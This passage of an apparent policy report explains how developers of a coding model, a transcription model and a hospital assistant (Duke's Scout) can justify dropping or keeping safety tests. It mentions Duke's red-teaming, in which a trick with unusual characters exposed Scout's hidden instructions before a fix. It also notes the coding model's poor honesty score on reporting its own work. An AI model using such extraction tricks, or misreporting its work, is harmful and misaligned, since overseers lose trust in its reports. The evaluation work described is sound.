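The developer must keep the biology tests and the weapons filters, because the model has the relevant knowledge and anyone with an account can ask for it. The developer can reuse test results from the general assistant after showing that fine-tuning left the model's knowledge unchanged. The model's cyberattack tests and safeguards should be at least as strict as the assistant's. The poor honesty score still counts, because customers use the model for chat as well as code. To address it, the developer can either improve the model's honesty or close off chat and show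 that the model reports truthfully on its own coding work.

The developer gets about one and a half of the five reductions it asked for. It could get more by replacing the API with an editor plug-in that returns only changes to code. If logs and hostile testing then confirmed that medical conversations had nearly disappeared, the medical screening could also be dropped. The verdict would become stricter if use outside coding grew beyond the 100,000 people assumed here. The developer would need a full new assessment before releasing the weights.

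### A transcription model

Another company trains a model from scratch to transcribe recorded speech and wants to skip every test for weapons, hacking, persuasion and flattery.

The assessor can check the claim that a model only transcribes speech in an afternoon, by playing it recordings that contain questions and instructions. When a voice asks how to culture a dangerous virus, a real transcription model writes down the question. If the model never answers one, in any language or wording the assessor tries, the company may skip the tests and filters for dangerous topics. This holds regardless of the number of users and largely regardless of how they access the model, because even someone who downloads the weights gets no hidden knowledge of virology.

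The company still has to make the model reliable for its intended use. It should test the model on different accents, people with speech impairments and noisy recordings, and check whether it invents words during silences. When a doctor dictates "fifteen milligrams", the model may write "fifty" in the patient's notes. This error occurs within the intended use, so the label does not excuse the company. Someone could also use the model to transcribe thousands of intercepted calls, but it would offer most such people little beyond the transcription software they can already get.

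The verdict would change if the company built its next version on a general language model, as it might to add meeting summaries. If the new version, when tested on the same recordings, answers a question instead of transcribing it, it has abilities that the old results don't cover, and the company has to start with the screening tests for those abilities.

### A clinical assistant in one hospital

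The last product searches and summarises patients' records for a hospital's doctors. It runs on a general-purpose model from an outside supplier, and only staff can log in. The hospital wants to skip the tests designed for public chatbots and to loosen the supplier's restrictions on answering questions about drugs and poisons.

Scout, a system built by Duke University's health system in North Carolina, shows what evidence a hospital can collect. It answers questions about one patient's record at a time, with a citation for each claim, and does not diagnose or recommend treatment. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff in seven specialties first used Scout in a randomised trial. They finished tasks in 37.6% less time, and their work met the accuracy and completeness standards the researchers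 had set in advance.

Duke's security staff then spent four months trying to break the system. They could not get data from one patient's record into another's, but they found a trick with unusual characters that exposed more of Scout's hidden instructions than it should have. Scout's developers fixed the problems before the wider launch in July 2026, when 8,306 staff accounts became eligible. Each user had to take a short course before using Scout, and Duke logs every question and answer.

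With evidence like this, the hypothetical hospital may skip tests of how the assistant treats children, lonely users or voters, because none of these groups has access to it. The hospital needn't repeat the supplier's biological weapons tests if the supplier ran them on the same model. It may also let the assistant refuse fewer requests, since a doctor treating a poisoned patient must be able to ask about lethal doses. The assistant's users are licensed clinicians who answer for their decisions, which provides some of the protection that makes off-label prescribing tolerable.

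Scout should meet a higher standard of accuracy than a public chatbot because the people at risk are patients, who far outnumber its users and can't see what it gets wrong. In 11 months, 2,635 people used Scout on the records of 37,002 patients. A review of 187 of its claims found no invented content, which is encouraging, but if those claims were a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6%. At that rate, the 80,465 tasks in the logs would contain more than 1,000 invented claims, even if each task produced only one claim. Scout's developers also ran the study, and they did not measure accuracy again or track patients' health after the launch.

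The hospital should keep and read its logs, because Scout's users can type any instruction about a record. Besides searching, they asked it to evaluate information and draft notes. A doctor who asks whether a patient's kidneys can tolerate a drug is quite close to asking for treatment advice.

If the hospital let the assistant recommend treatments or enter orders, those functions would need a new trial and might need FDA clearance. Opening the assistant to patients would restore the need for tests involving vulnerable users and for refusals of requests about overdoses. A second hospital could reuse the supplier's results and much of the security review, but it would have to check the assistant's accuracy on its own records, because its doctors may write their notes differently.
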